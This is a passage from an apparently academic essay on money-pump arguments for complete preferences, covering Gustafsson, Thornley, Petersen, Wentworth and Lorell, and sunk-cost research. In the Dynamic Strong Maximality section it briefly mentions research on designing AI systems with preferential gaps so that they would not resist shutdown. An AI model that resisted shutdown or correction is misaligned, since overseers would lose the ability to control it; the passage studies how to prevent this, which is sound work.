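The rationale for the broader precaution rule, that the owner has something to lose and nothing to gain, seems to treat gaps as if they were ties. Suppose that, after refusing the third offer, the owner would have a one-in-a-million chance of taking B− and would almost certainly end up with A. If A and the album were exactly tied, even this tiny risk of paying a fee would be a reason to take the album at once. But with a gap, one of the rankings the owner is undecided between puts A well above the album, and on that ranking it is better to refuse. So the owner needn't prefer the album to the gamble, yet the rule requires them to take the album. This deprives the rule of independent support,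 though it doesn't refute the derivation in steps 1 to 6.

The pump also requires the gap to persist when either option is made slightly worse. The dealer's original two trades soured only the egg, while the four-offer series also sours the album. Gustafsson assumes that if a gap persists when one option is soured, it also persists under some souring of the other, because whatever makes the options hard to compare should apply in both directions. He considers the objection that some options have no sourings. For example, someone might be unable to compare existing with never having existed, and nothing could make never having existed slightly worse. He sets such cases aside because nobody will ever face a choice with that outcome.

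The assumption about sourings is probably the least vulnerable part of the argument. It looks safe if we represent gaps with several utility functions, because at least one function must rank the album above A, and it will still do so if the fee is small enough. If money comes only in whole dollars, the dealer could charge a small chance of losing a dollar instead.

### Where the argument needs separability

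Without separability, the derivation of the precaution rule fails at step 3. If taking A− after giving up A is irrational, then the second trade is the irrational choice that decomposition requires the pair to contain. Steps 4 and 6 no longer follow, and the owner may trade the egg for the album as long as they then keep the album.

The four-offer pump would fail even if we accepted the precaution rule on other grounds. Suppose rationality forbids people to take anything they like less than an option they have turned down. An owner who has refused the album can't take B− at the fourth offer, so refusing the third offer would leave them with A and no risk of a fee. They can't take A−− at the second offer either, because they have already refused A−. So refusing the first offer can lead only to A or to the album. The owner likes A more than A− and doesn't like the album less than A−, so under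 the broader precaution rule it would be irrational to pay the dollar.

Gustafsson concedes that a requirement to keep to one's plan unless one prefers to depart from it would block his argument. A habit of keeping to one's plan wouldn't block it, because the habit wouldn't make it irrational to take B− at the fourth offer, and the precaution rule depends on which later choices would be irrational, not on which ones the owner will make. So an owner with a reliable habit could refuse all four offers and keep the egg and ten dollars, and on Gustafsson's view they would still have made a mistake by not paying.

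## Choice rules that remember what was turned down

The policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have turned down comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who defended it in 2023. He argued that the policy protects agents with incomplete preferences from every money pump meant to show that such preferences are irrational, and that it never makes them act against a preference.

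### Why the policy never overrules a preference

Thornley assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows all the offers in advance, and can use backward induction. Suppose the agent can take X now or choose between Y and Z later.

1. If the agent preferred X to both Y and Z, it would foresee this and take X. So if it goes on, there is at least one of them to which it does not prefer X.
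2. Suppose the policy then made it act against a preference. The policy would have to exclude one option, say Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, and leave it with Z, although it prefers Y to Z.
3. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z.
4. So it prefers X to both, which contradicts step 1.

The transitivity assumption ensures that the policy never allows an option while excluding a better one, because whenever it excludes an option it also excludes everything the agent likes less. The foresight assumption ensures that the policy always leaves something to choose. Without foresight, an agent could turn down X and then have to choose between two sourings of X, both of which the policy would exclude.

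Thornley says that the proof extends easily to larger trees, and a short argument shows why. If strict preferences are transitive, any finite tree contains at least one outcome such that the agent prefers no other outcome in the tree to it. An agent that heads for this outcome never turns down anything it prefers to it, so the policy never prevents the agent from reaching that outcome.

In the Precaution Money Pump, A is such an outcome, and the policy lets the owner refuse every offer and keep A. But the policy doesn't stop the owner from paying $1 at the first offer, since they haven't turned anything down yet. Thornley has also described a fuller rule, Caprice, named after Brian Weatherson's similar rule for agents with several probability functions. Under Caprice, the owner also won't settle for an option when they can see a way to get something they prefer.

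| Offer | Result of accepting | Does the fuller rule exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| First | A− (egg and $9) | Yes, because the owner can still keep A |
| Second | A−− (egg and $8) | Yes, because the owner can still keep A and has refused A− |
| Third | B (album) | No |
| Fourth | B− (album, less a $1 fee) | Yes, because the owner has refused B |

The owner ends up with A, or with the album if they choose to swap for it, and pays nothing in either case.

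Mr. S. doesn't get this protection. The policy could save his $25 only by making him turn down C for A, against his preference, as Thornley accepts. The proof doesn't apply to him because step 3 needs transitivity. The fuller rule helps him even less. His preferences run in a circle, so whichever outcome he aims for, he can see a way to something he prefers, and the rule therefore excludes all four.

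### Keeping what one has

*Constructive Decision Theory* lists the economists Michael Mandler and Robert Aumann among those who argued that rationality does not require complete preferences. Mandler also argued that incomplete preferences can make it rational to choose intransitively. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes that he also examined how the case for completeness depends on whether preferences are states of mind or are inferred from choices.

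Suppose the owner maintains the status quo, swapping what they have only for something they prefer. If they have the album, they won't swap it for the egg and $10. If they have the egg and $9, they won't swap it for the album, but they will swap it for the egg and $10. An observer who took every choice to express a preference would conclude that the owner prefers the egg and $9 to the album, the album to the egg and $10, and the egg and $10 to the egg and $9. These preferences would form a cycle, but nobody can use it to take the owner's money, because the owner swaps only for something they prefer.

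*Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a similar rule from the economist Truman Bewley, under which an agent leaves a default option only for one it prefers. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, uses incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with what they have and put off choosing. *Choices without preferences* (2025) builds on work of this kind to give a rational analysis of several well-known anomalies in human choice, so what looks like a bias may be a reasonable way to choose when preferences are incomplete.

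Maintaining the status quo doesn't require the owner to remember what they gave up. Someone who received the album from a relative would keep it too, so the two choose alike, as separability requires. But the habit can also make the owner miss an improvement. Let A+ be the egg with $11, and suppose the dealer offers the album for A and then A+ for the album. The owner has no preference between A+ and the album, so they would refuse the second trade. If they foresee this, they know the first trade would leave them with the album, so they refuse it too and end up with A when they could have had A+.

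Thornley raises this problem against the status quo rule. An owner who follows Caprice won't settle for A when they can see a way to A+, so they make at least the first trade.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a more general rule and proves what it achieves. Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps in designing AI systems that would not resist being shut down prompted the work. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it. An agent is opportunistic if non-forcing pumps don't work on it either, so that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An invulnerable agent is both. The owner who maintains the status quo is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because they miss the extra dollar.

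The new rule develops Strong Maximality, a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). Strong Maximality first discards every option to which the chooser prefers another. It then discards any option that the chooser considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Suppose the owner prefers A to A−, is indifferent between A− and an antique clock, and has no view about how the clock compares with A. A more usual rule would allow either A or the clock. Strong Maximality allows only A, because the owner considers the clock no better than A−, which the rule discards.

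The owner's weak preferences in this example aren't transitive. If they were, the owner would prefer A to the clock. Bradley thinks rationality doesn't require transitivity when preferences are incomplete. In his view, it is enough that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one, a condition called Suzumura consistency. He proves that Strong Maximality always leaves something to choose if and only if preferences meet this condition, which Mr. S.'s preferences violate.

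Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. At any point, the agent may follow a plan if it passes two tests:

- The plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- No other plan that passes the first test was more choiceworthy earlier.

At the second of the dealer's two original offers, the owner can keep the album or take A−. Both plans pass the first test. Keeping the album was also acceptable at the start, but ending up with A− was not, because A was available. The second test therefore excludes A−. This test applies only to plans that have passed the first, so it can't make the agent act against a preference.

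Petersen proves separate results for the different ways of choosing in a decision tree, assuming the agent's preferences stay the same. If a naive agent follows the rule and there are no chance events, any plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries it out, and no unacceptable plan becomes acceptable later. The agent therefore ends up with an outcome that was strongly maximal at the start. The same consistency holds with chance events, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

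An agent that uses backward induction doesn't need this restriction, but it needs a way to deal with gaps. Petersen borrows a solution from Rabinowicz, in which the agent works through the tree once for each choice it might make at the gap and compares the results. Strong Maximality isn't enough to make this agent opportunistic, but Dynamic Strong Maximality is. A resolute agent is the easiest case, since it picks a good plan at the start and carries it out.

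These results refute the claim that an agent with gaps must sometimes risk a sure loss. Petersen develops the subject further in a paper in *Theory and Decision*.

### Whether the gaps close over time

If an agent keeps using its past refusals to settle open choices, perhaps it will eventually behave as if it had complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows the decision tree. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But both plans were open to it at the start, and we have learned only which one it picked.

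John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this just moves the problem to the beginning, because once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that the resemblance disappears when we try to predict other choices. If an agent choosing from A, A+ and the album never takes A, an observer could explain this by saying that the agent is indifferent between A+ and the album. But the observer would then have to predict that the agent would always choose the album with an extra dollar over A+, and an agent with a gap might not.

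Both seem partly right. For any single path through a tree, we can find complete preferences that would have produced it, but to predict what the agent would do in a different tree, we still need to know where its preferences are incomplete.

The problem is harder when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the owner swaps A for the album, expecting no further offers, and the dealer then returns with the egg and $9. Under Thornley's policy, the owner must refuse. The same is true under an extended version of Petersen's rule, which also takes account of options that the agent knew it could have had before the surprise. Refusing leaves the owner no worse off by their own preferences. But someone who never had the chance of A could choose either the album or the egg and $9, so for the owner the gap between those two options has in effect closed.

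Petersen proves limits on how far this can go in trees without chance events. If the surprises only reveal new routes to outcomes the agent already knew it could reach, no gaps close. Another limit applies when the surprises bring new outcomes and all the outcomes can be sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but no two from different classes. For example, the egg with various sums of money might be one class, the album with various sums another, and a piano with various sums a third. In that case, the agent remains free to choose among the best outcomes of each class, however many choices it has faced.

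That may be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the owner once turned down a collector's offer of the egg and $1,000 and took the album instead. If they later face a surprise choice between the album and the egg with $500, they must take the album. The gap between the album and the egg with $1,000 remains, but they may never get that offer again. Most choices people face are not between the best things of each kind they could ever have had.

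Surprises can also leave no option that Thornley's policy permits. Suppose the owner takes the album, a court unexpectedly awards it to a cousin, and the owner must now choose between the egg with $9 and the egg with $8. The owner has already turned down the egg with $10, so the policy excludes both. The egg with $9 is obviously the sensible choice, and Petersen's rule selects it because past choices matter under that rule only after the present options have been compared. Thornley states his policy as a flat prohibition, though it could easily work the same way.

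It is also less clear why anyone should follow such a policy when they couldn't have foreseen the later offer. Suppose a musician once turned down an accountancy job and still has no preference between the two careers. Years later, a firm offers them a similar job at a slightly lower salary. Under the policy, they would remain a musician, but it is hard to see what they would gain. If they take the job, they will be worse off than if they had accepted the first one, but as Thornley himself points out, a loss that someone couldn't foresee need not mean that their preferences are defective.

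Remembering past refusals doesn't help with missed gains either. If the owner keeps A and then learns that swapping it for the album would have led to A+, it is too late to swap. Petersen notes that complete preferences wouldn't have helped, since an agent indifferent between A and the album could have made the same mistake.

### The case for filling the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps can do better, even by its present preferences, if it commits itself to filling them. They imagine having to share a pizza. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They swap their pizza for another only if they both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two, just as the owner has a gap between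 the album and each version of the egg.

Their model has several rounds of random offers, but a simpler case shows how the argument works. Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and have time for one swap. If they have mushroom, there is a one-in-five chance that someone will offer them anchovy. If they have anchovy, someone will certainly offer them pepperoni. Normally John would veto the first swap and David the second. So they sign a contract beforehand that John will always allow the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will use a random device to allow the swap from anchovy to pepperoni with a one-in-five chance.

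| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| With the contract | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The chance of anchovy is unchanged, and a tenth of the total probability has moved from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a pair like this can keep improving its prospects through such contracts until a single utility function can represent its preferences. They assume that both parties have the same beliefs about future offers and that bargaining doesn't break down.

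The argument works well against agents that maintain the status quo. John and David miss out on pepperoni, as the owner missed out on A+, because they won't accept an intermediate option they don't prefer to what they have. Thornley and Petersen both object that agents with gaps needn't choose this way. An agent that follows Caprice or Dynamic Strong Maximality won't stay with mushroom if it can see a route through anchovy to pepperoni, so it doesn't need a contract. Petersen adds that a single agent with gaps differs from a committee whose members have complete preferences and can bargain.

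Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which offers they will get. When John and David decide whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, they may not know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. Thornley answered that an agent can include the chances of later offers in its decision tree. Suppose the owner can swap A for the album, and there is an even chance that the dealer will then offer A+ for it. If the owner would accept that offer, the first trade amounts to a gamble between A+ and the album. An owner who prefers this gamble to A should make the trade, and one who has no preference can either trade or keep A.

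One might object that the owner should definitely take the gamble, since its result will never be worse than A in their view, and will be better half the time. The principle behind this objection is that you should prefer one gamble to another if it never turns out worse by your preferences and sometimes turns out better. Thornley shows that for agents with gaps this principle leads to a cycle. Let B+ be the album with an extra dollar, and consider some gambles on the same coin:

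- The owner must prefer the album to a gamble that gives B− on heads and A+ on tails, because the album is better on heads and there is a gap on tails.
- They must prefer that gamble to A, because A+ is better than A on tails and there is a gap on heads.
- They must prefer A to a gamble that gives A− on heads and B+ on tails, because A is better on heads and there is a gap on tails.
- They must prefer that gamble to the album, because B+ is better than the album on tails and there is a gap on heads.

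This seems to be a good reason to reject the principle. But Wentworth and Lorell could rely on a weaker one, which Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call Stochastic Dominance. It requires you to prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer. By this standard the contract is an improvement, because it gives you something better with probability one tenth and changes nothing else.

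Francis and Gustafsson also discuss Statewise Maximality, which says you need not disprefer a gamble if it is guaranteed not to result in an outcome you disprefer. This principle allows John and David to turn the contract down. Whenever the contract makes a difference, it replaces mushroom with anchovy or anchovy with pepperoni, and as a pair they have no preference in either case. So whether they must want the contract depends on whether they should consider the overall chances or what happens in each case.

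Thornley also questions whether filling a gap always helps, even for an agent that can't see ahead. Suppose such an agent chooses A with probability p and otherwise chooses the album. Half the time, choosing the album would have led to A+, and half the time, choosing A would have led to B+. The agent misses a better version of what it chose with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is one half whatever p is, so committing to always choose A, or always choose the album, would make no difference. Filling the gap reduces missed gains only if some offers are more likely than others, as they were for John and David.

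People usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because if those changed they might choose things they now like less. Thornley concedes that the owner has no such reason to protect a gap. If they came to prefer the album to A, they would choose the album, which they don't mind choosing now. This doesn't show that they should fill the gap, but it suggests that nothing in their preferences would make them resist if something else filled it.

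### Gustafsson's replies

Gustafsson replied to Thornley that the policy is a form of resolute choice he had already criticised in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where he called it the conservative approach. An agent following this policy takes the past into account only when its preferences don't settle what to choose. More demanding forms of resolute choice would require Mr. S. to keep to his plan against his preferences.

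His main objection is the familiar one about sunk costs. At the second offer, remembering the egg and $10 gives the owner no reason to exclude A−.

He also argues that the wish to avoid money pumps can't justify the policy by itself, because the owner could avoid them equally well by completing their preferences. This is true, but the same reasoning counts against using the pump alone to justify completeness, since the policy would also prevent the loss. The policy has the advantage of leaving the owner's preferences as they are. To complete them, the owner would have to start preferring the egg or the album, or become indifferent between them, perhaps without any reason to do so.

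Gustafsson, however, describes his argument as having two parts, a money pump that assumes separability and a defence of separability, and says the second part rules out Thornley's policy. So the dispute depends on whether that defence succeeds.

Thornley's aims are partly different. He mainly asks whether capable artificial agents would end up with complete preferences, so he only needs to know whether agents with incomplete preferences could follow the policy and whether it would work. Petersen's proofs likewise concern what happens to agents who follow a certain rule. Gustafsson could accept all of this, since separability allows an agent to have a habit of following such a rule.

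To block his argument for completeness, one has to go further and say that taking A− would be irrational. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, allows for a view like this. He considers a series of choices involving two holidays that you can't compare, scuba diving and a safari, and argues that people with incomplete preferences can be rational over time. He also suggests that the relation between what we prefer and what we may rationally choose is subtler than philosophers usually assume. Perhaps, then, it would be irrational for the owner to take A− even though they don't prefer the album to it. Defenders of that view would still have to explain why someone who never had the egg may rationally take A−.

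## Whether reasons from the past expire

Anyone who says that the owner of the egg should refuse A− after giving up A has to explain why the lost egg and ten dollars still count for anything. The natural thought is that they don't. People choose in order to get what they want from here on, and the owner can't get A from here. The argument goes like this:

1. The point of a choice is to serve the agent's ends.
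2. A choice can serve an end only by affecting something that is still open.
3. Nothing the owner does at the second offer can bring back A.
4. So the fact that A was available gives the owner no reason to choose either way.

The first three steps are hard to deny, but they show only that the owner can't be aiming to get A back. The owner could still have some other aim to which A is relevant. For example, someone who decides to write a thank-you letter to an old teacher does so because of what the teacher did, without trying to change it.

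In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen gives the name "Principle of Future Exclusivity" to the view that past events matter only insofar as they affect future outcomes. He accepts that we can't change what happened, but denies that the principle follows, because later events can change the significance of earlier ones. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Arthur Danto, even a chronicler who knew everything happening in 1618 could not have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that depended on the following decades.

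Similarly, by the second offer the owner has already given up A, but they can still affect whether they end up with something they like less than A. They will if they take A− but not if they keep the album. The argument therefore needs another premise, that nobody should care how their result compares with what they could have had. That premise may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that the past is fixed.

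In Kauppinen's own cases, the past seems relevant even to someone who has no preference between the options ahead. Sally, an architecture student, would be equally happy with her school's Classical prize or its Modernist prize, and can have only one. She flips a coin, immerses herself in rococo architecture and comes up with a new thesis about it. The Classical judges offer her their prize. Then the Modernist judges offer her theirs, explaining that they saw how hard she worked and had never given the prize to anyone from her minority group. Sally now prefers the Classical prize, and this seems reasonable. Her preference doesn't seem to be merely a way of avoiding bad feelings, since she wouldn't think that a pill to remove those feelings made the prizes equally good.

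Sally's case is only partly like the owner's. She cares about work she really did and wants her success to result from it. The owner would have to care about an outcome that never happened, and it is harder to see why that should matter.

### The opera ticket

Economics textbooks warn against one way of letting the past influence a choice. Suppose you paid $100 for an opera ticket two weeks ago. Tonight you would rather stay at home, and you can't return the ticket or give it away. If you had found the ticket in the street, you would stay in. But you paid for it, so you go. The $100 is a sunk cost, which you can't recover whatever you do, and by going out you also lose a pleasant evening.

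Doody discusses this example in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*. On his definition, you honour sunk costs if you choose one option but would have chosen the other, all else equal, had you not sunk the costs. He observes that this appears to violate separability, since you would choose differently if the decision tree began tonight.

The opera ticket is less clear evidence for separability than it looks, because a narrower principle also explains why attending to the past seems silly there. Kauppinen agrees that honouring real sunk costs is irrational, but counts a past investment as sunk only if nothing you do now or later will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. Using the ticket doesn't make it a noticeably better purchase, so its cost is sunk. But years of work on a difficult relationship may turn out to have been worthwhile if the couple stay together, so not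 all of that investment need be sunk.

Counting only future harm can also have uncomfortable results. In the puzzle that opens *Moral Sunk Costs*, you are pursuing a worthy goal that requires doing some harm, and you decided at the outset how much harm it was worth. You have since done harm without making any progress. Now you can reach the goal by doing further harm, no greater than your original limit. If only future harm counts, the limit seems to reset, and it could reset again if this attempt failed too. Here the past gives you a reason to stop, whereas people who honor sunk costs usually feel that it gives them a reason to continue.

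### Four defences of honouring the past

Robert Nozick defended honouring sunk costs as an aid to self-control. If you know that you will use whatever you have paid for, you can buy a year's gym membership now and rely on your reluctance to waste it to get you to the gym on days when you would rather stay in bed. As Doody reports, David Ramsay Steele criticised this defence largely because it shows only that the tendency to honour sunk costs is useful. You can have a reason to be someone who goes to the gym because you paid, even if having paid is not a reason to go.

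Steele seems right about that. A person who could keep to their exercise routine without the tendency would lose nothing by giving up the tendency. The same criticism would apply to an owner who refused A− only because a habit of refusing keeps them out of money pumps. This would show that the habit is useful, which nobody disputes, but not that taking A− would be a mistake.

Thomas Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) defends the act of honouring sunk costs itself. In an example quoted in *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), people have made large sacrifices for something valuable, you prefer that their sacrifices not be in vain, and what you do now can determine whether they were. *One Shouldn't Worry About Sunk Costs* (2013) repeats a related case from Elizabeth Anderson, in which a couple who have spent their lives building up a family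 restaurant decline to sell it to a big chain because they don't want their life stories to be those of successful sell-outs.

These people care about something they can still affect, so they aren't making the mistake of trying to recover what is gone. But for the same reason, it is doubtful that they are honouring sunk costs at all. *Sunk Costs* (2004) notes that Kelly is less concerned to defend honouring sunk costs than to defend actions usually described that way. Kelly's account also applies only to people who want their past efforts to serve their original purpose. If you bought the opera ticket just to have the option of going, you achieve that purpose even if you stay at home.

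Doody's own account starts from the fact that we often feel no pull from past spending. We don't burn down our houses to get some use out of our fire insurance, or wear a rented raincoat in bright sunshine. We also don't feel much pressure to go to the opera if the ticket office mistakenly gave us a ticket in place of a $100 bill, although we are out of pocket by the same amount as if we had bought it.

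To explain the difference, Doody introduces diachronic misfortune. You suffer it when your choices lead to an outcome you consider worse than one you could have had by choosing differently. This can happen to a perfectly rational person who loses a sensible bet. Doody thinks we feel pressure to honour sunk costs when carrying on would let us tell a plausible story in which we suffered no such misfortune. If you go to the opera, people may think you wanted to go all along, but wearing a raincoat on a sunny day only draws attention to the bad bet.

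Doody thinks it is reasonable to care about such stories. People prefer to cooperate with those who are predictable and successful, so he suggests that social evolution has given us a desire to hide our misfortunes, and that we now care about hiding them for its own sake. He compares this desire to our taste for sweet things, which we developed because sugar provides energy, though it isn't unreasonable to enjoy a sweetener that provides none.

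This is a plausible account of why people honour sunk costs, but it is a weaker defence than Kelly's, because Kelly's agents want their past to have been worthwhile, while Doody's want it to look worthwhile and will sit through an opera they don't enjoy for that purpose. Doody accepts that someone whose main aim is to make money shouldn't honour sunk costs. For others, it depends on how much they mind looking unlucky.

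### Is refusing A− the same mistake?

Gustafsson considers A a sunk cost by the time of the second offer. The owner resembles the opera-goer in that both give a reason for their choice that mentions something they can't get back. But following that reason affects them differently. Mr. S. is a useful comparison, because he could have saved his $25 by refusing anything he liked less than a job he had turned down.

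| Agent | What they do because of the past | What they would prefer if they ignored it | What this costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opera-goer | Goes out | Staying at home | A more pleasant evening |
| Mr. S., at the third offer | Keeps A because he turned down B | C | A job he prefers |
| The owner, at the second offer | Keeps the album because they gave up A | Neither option | Nothing |

The sunk cost reasoner typically accepts a worse option, and so does Mr. S., at least judging by his preference between the two jobs he can still get. The owner doesn't accept a worse option, and may not even meet Doody's definition of honouring sunk costs, since someone with the same preferences who had never owned the egg could also have kept the album.

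The losses also come at different times. The opera-goer has already lost $100 when deciding whether to go, so they can no longer avoid diachronic misfortune, only hide it. The owner has suffered no misfortune when the dealer makes the second offer, because they don't prefer A to the album. They will suffer it only if they take A−. Cutting one's losses is therefore good advice for the opera-goer, but it doesn't apply to an owner who keeps the album.

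Gustafsson could reply that a bad reason is still bad when following it does no harm. Someone who always breaks ties by consulting a horoscope never gets an option they consider worse, but the horoscope gives them no reason to choose either one. This seems a fair reply to anyone who thinks the owner is beyond criticism just because refusing leaves them no worse off. The owner may refuse A− for a bad reason, or for no reason, without choosing irrationally. But to show that taking A− would be irrational, one has to find something in the owner's history that counts against it.

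Kelly's defence might provide such a reason for some owners. An owner who gave up the egg to get the album may want that sacrifice to have achieved its purpose, and swapping the album for A− would make it pointless. This owner has a good reason to refuse, but only because of what they care about. Someone who traded out of curiosity has no such reason, and neither does someone who, like Anna, turned down a better jasmine tea and never thought of it as a sacrifice. So Kelly's defence can justify particular refusals, but it doesn't support a general requirement not to take anything worse than what one has given up.

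### Which choice to regret

Perhaps regret could support a more general requirement, since almost everyone dislikes looking back on a better option they could have had. In Loomes and Sugden's regret theory, your satisfaction with a result depends partly on what you would have got had you chosen differently, and you take this into account when you choose.

Gustafsson replied to their use of this idea against money pumps by arguing that the owner would regret the first trade, so anticipated regret doesn't help at the second offer. This seems right about what the owner would regret, but it is less helpful for deciding which choice was irrational, since people regret sensible bets when they lose. An owner who trades for the album and keeps it has nothing to regret, so the first trade becomes regrettable only because of the second. One could say the owner should regret going back on a good exchange.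 Gustafsson would ask what the owner would have gained by sticking with it, and the owner couldn't name anything they prefer. They could only say they would have avoided ending up with less than they started with, which brings back the question of whether that is worth caring about.

Regret theory is also more forward-looking than it may seem. As Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, point out, its agents choose today so as to have less regret tomorrow. Eyster and colleagues instead model people who choose today so as to justify what they did yesterday. Such a person picks an action, and also an outlook that would make their conduct reasonable, to maximise

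(1 − γ) · u(what they do) + γ · [v(what they do) − v(the best they could have done)].

The function u is the person's real utility function, and v is the utility function of an outlook they adopt and could plausibly hold. "What they do" covers both the earlier choice and the present one. "The best they could have done" means the best course open to them from the start, judged by v and with hindsight. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they want to justify themselves. Since the last term includes options the person didn't take, their present choice can depend on what they passed up.

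In the leading example, Bob has paid $100 for a ticket to a basketball game, and there is a snowstorm. The game is worth $180 to him, and driving through the snow is as bad for him as losing $200. Including the ticket price, he loses $100 if he stays at home and $120 if he goes. But if he goes, he can tell himself that he loves basketball and that the game is worth at least $300 to him, so buying the ticket was no mistake. He will go if γ is more than one sixth. If someone had given him the ticket and he had lost the $100 through a high utility bill instead, he would have no past choice to justify, and he would stay at home.

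The theory also suggests that an owner who wants to justify the first trade would refuse the second. If they take A−, their conduct can't look good on any plausible outlook, because ten dollars is better than nine on all of them. If they keep the album, they can decide that they always preferred it to the egg. The theory assumes that the agent has a single real utility function, so it doesn't strictly cover gaps, but the same reasoning applies.

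So the motive that leads Bob to go out in a snowstorm could save the owner a dollar. This should make us cautious about our sense that something is wrong with taking A−. We may feel that way because the two trades together leave the owner with no excuse, whether or not either trade was irrational.

### What people do with past costs

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer 1985) reports the best-known experiment on sunk costs, run at the Ohio University Theater. The experimenters randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. They left out six people who were buying as couples, and counted the others' used tickets by their colour-coded stubs.

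| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who paid full price used more tickets in the first half of the season than those who got a discount, although everyone could see the same plays at no extra cost. The evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests, because the groups were small and the difference was significant only on a one-sided test of the first five plays. A $2 discount also had about as much effect as a $7 one, which is odd if people were responding to how much they had spent.

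Later field experiments had mixed results. Ketel, Linde and colleagues (2016), in *Tuition fees and sunk-cost effects*, gave random discounts to students who had signed up for extra tutorials. In the full sample, students who paid more did not attend more. An earlier version, *Tuition Fees as a Commitment Device* (2014), reports an effect among the 45% of students whose answers to hypothetical questions suggested they were prone to honour sunk costs. Oosterbeek, in *Does paying for education affect attendance?*, describes an experiment in Ecuador in which free school uniforms lowered attendance by about two percentage points, and interprets this as a sunk cost effect.

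Hypothetical questions give clearer results. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the more expensive trip. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) put a standard sunk cost question to over 2,000 people in two waves. On average, people said they would make 14.9 purchases without a sunk cost and 10.6 with one, and the second wave gave similar figures. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, reviewed 98 estimates of the effect. They think part of the confusion arises because researchers haven't separated decisions about using something already paid for from decisions about continuing a project.

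Perhaps the cleanest demonstration comes from Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*. People recruited online counted letters in blocks of text to earn a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $10. The experimenters then unexpectedly offered to exchange it for one with a 20% chance of $10. Of the 268 people who had earned their ticket, 23% kept it. Of 197 others who had received the same ticket without working for it, only 7% did. Some of the first group's reluctance was therefore just attachment to what they had, but most of it seems to have come from the work. (Effort doesn't always have this effect. FORRT's *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three failed attempts to reproduce an earlier finding about it.)

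In each of these studies, people who let the past influence their choice give something up. The lottery is the most extreme case, since nobody who wants money has a reason to prefer the lower chance. So the experiments measure how often people behave like the opera-goer, but they provide very little evidence about people in the owner's position.

### Missed bargains and gambles in stages

The psychologist Orit Tykocinski and colleagues studied forgone options more directly in 1995. In one of their scenarios, people imagined that they had missed a discount on a ski pass and could now buy it for $90, still below the regular price of $100. They were less willing to buy it if the price they had missed was $40 than if it was $80. Psychologists use the term inaction inertia for this tendency to pass up a worthwhile offer after missing a much better one.

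Here people do seem to respond to an option they no longer have, but psychologists disagree about why. One explanation is that buying the pass for $90 would remind them of the bargain they missed. If they refuse it to avoid that unpleasant feeling, they may stay at home when they would rather be skiing, so a dislike of settling for less can go wrong when the alternative is to get nothing. The other explanation is that the $40 offer makes them think the pass isn't worth much more than $40. The missed offer is then evidence about value, and using it is consistent with separability.

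Economists have tested separability with gambles that take place in stages. In a 1998 experiment, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden gave different groups versions of the same choice between a safer and a riskier gamble. One group simply made the choice. A second chose only after getting through an earlier lottery. A third had to commit to a choice before that lottery took place. If people's choices satisfy separability, the first two groups should choose alike, because the lottery is over by the time the second group chooses. The experimenters found no significant difference between those two groups, but they did find one between the second and third.

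John Hey and Gianna Lotito (2009) studied how people handle decision trees as a whole, using both their choices and the values they placed on the trees. Like the experiments Wakker cites, this one concerned chances that didn't come about, and nobody in it had turned anything down. Hey and Lotito classified most people as either naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and found very few who used backward induction. If this is typical, the foresighted agents who pay in the Upfront Money Pump are rare, and many people keep to plans that they should reconsider according to the standard theory.

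A closer test of the owner's case would be to find people with a gap between two goods, offer all of them B or A−, and let only half of them give up A first. If those who had given up A chose A− less often, we would know that forgone options influence people even when they have no other preference to guide them. We still wouldn't know whether forgone options should influence them, because common habits can be irrational, as honouring sunk costs and making mistakes in arithmetic are.

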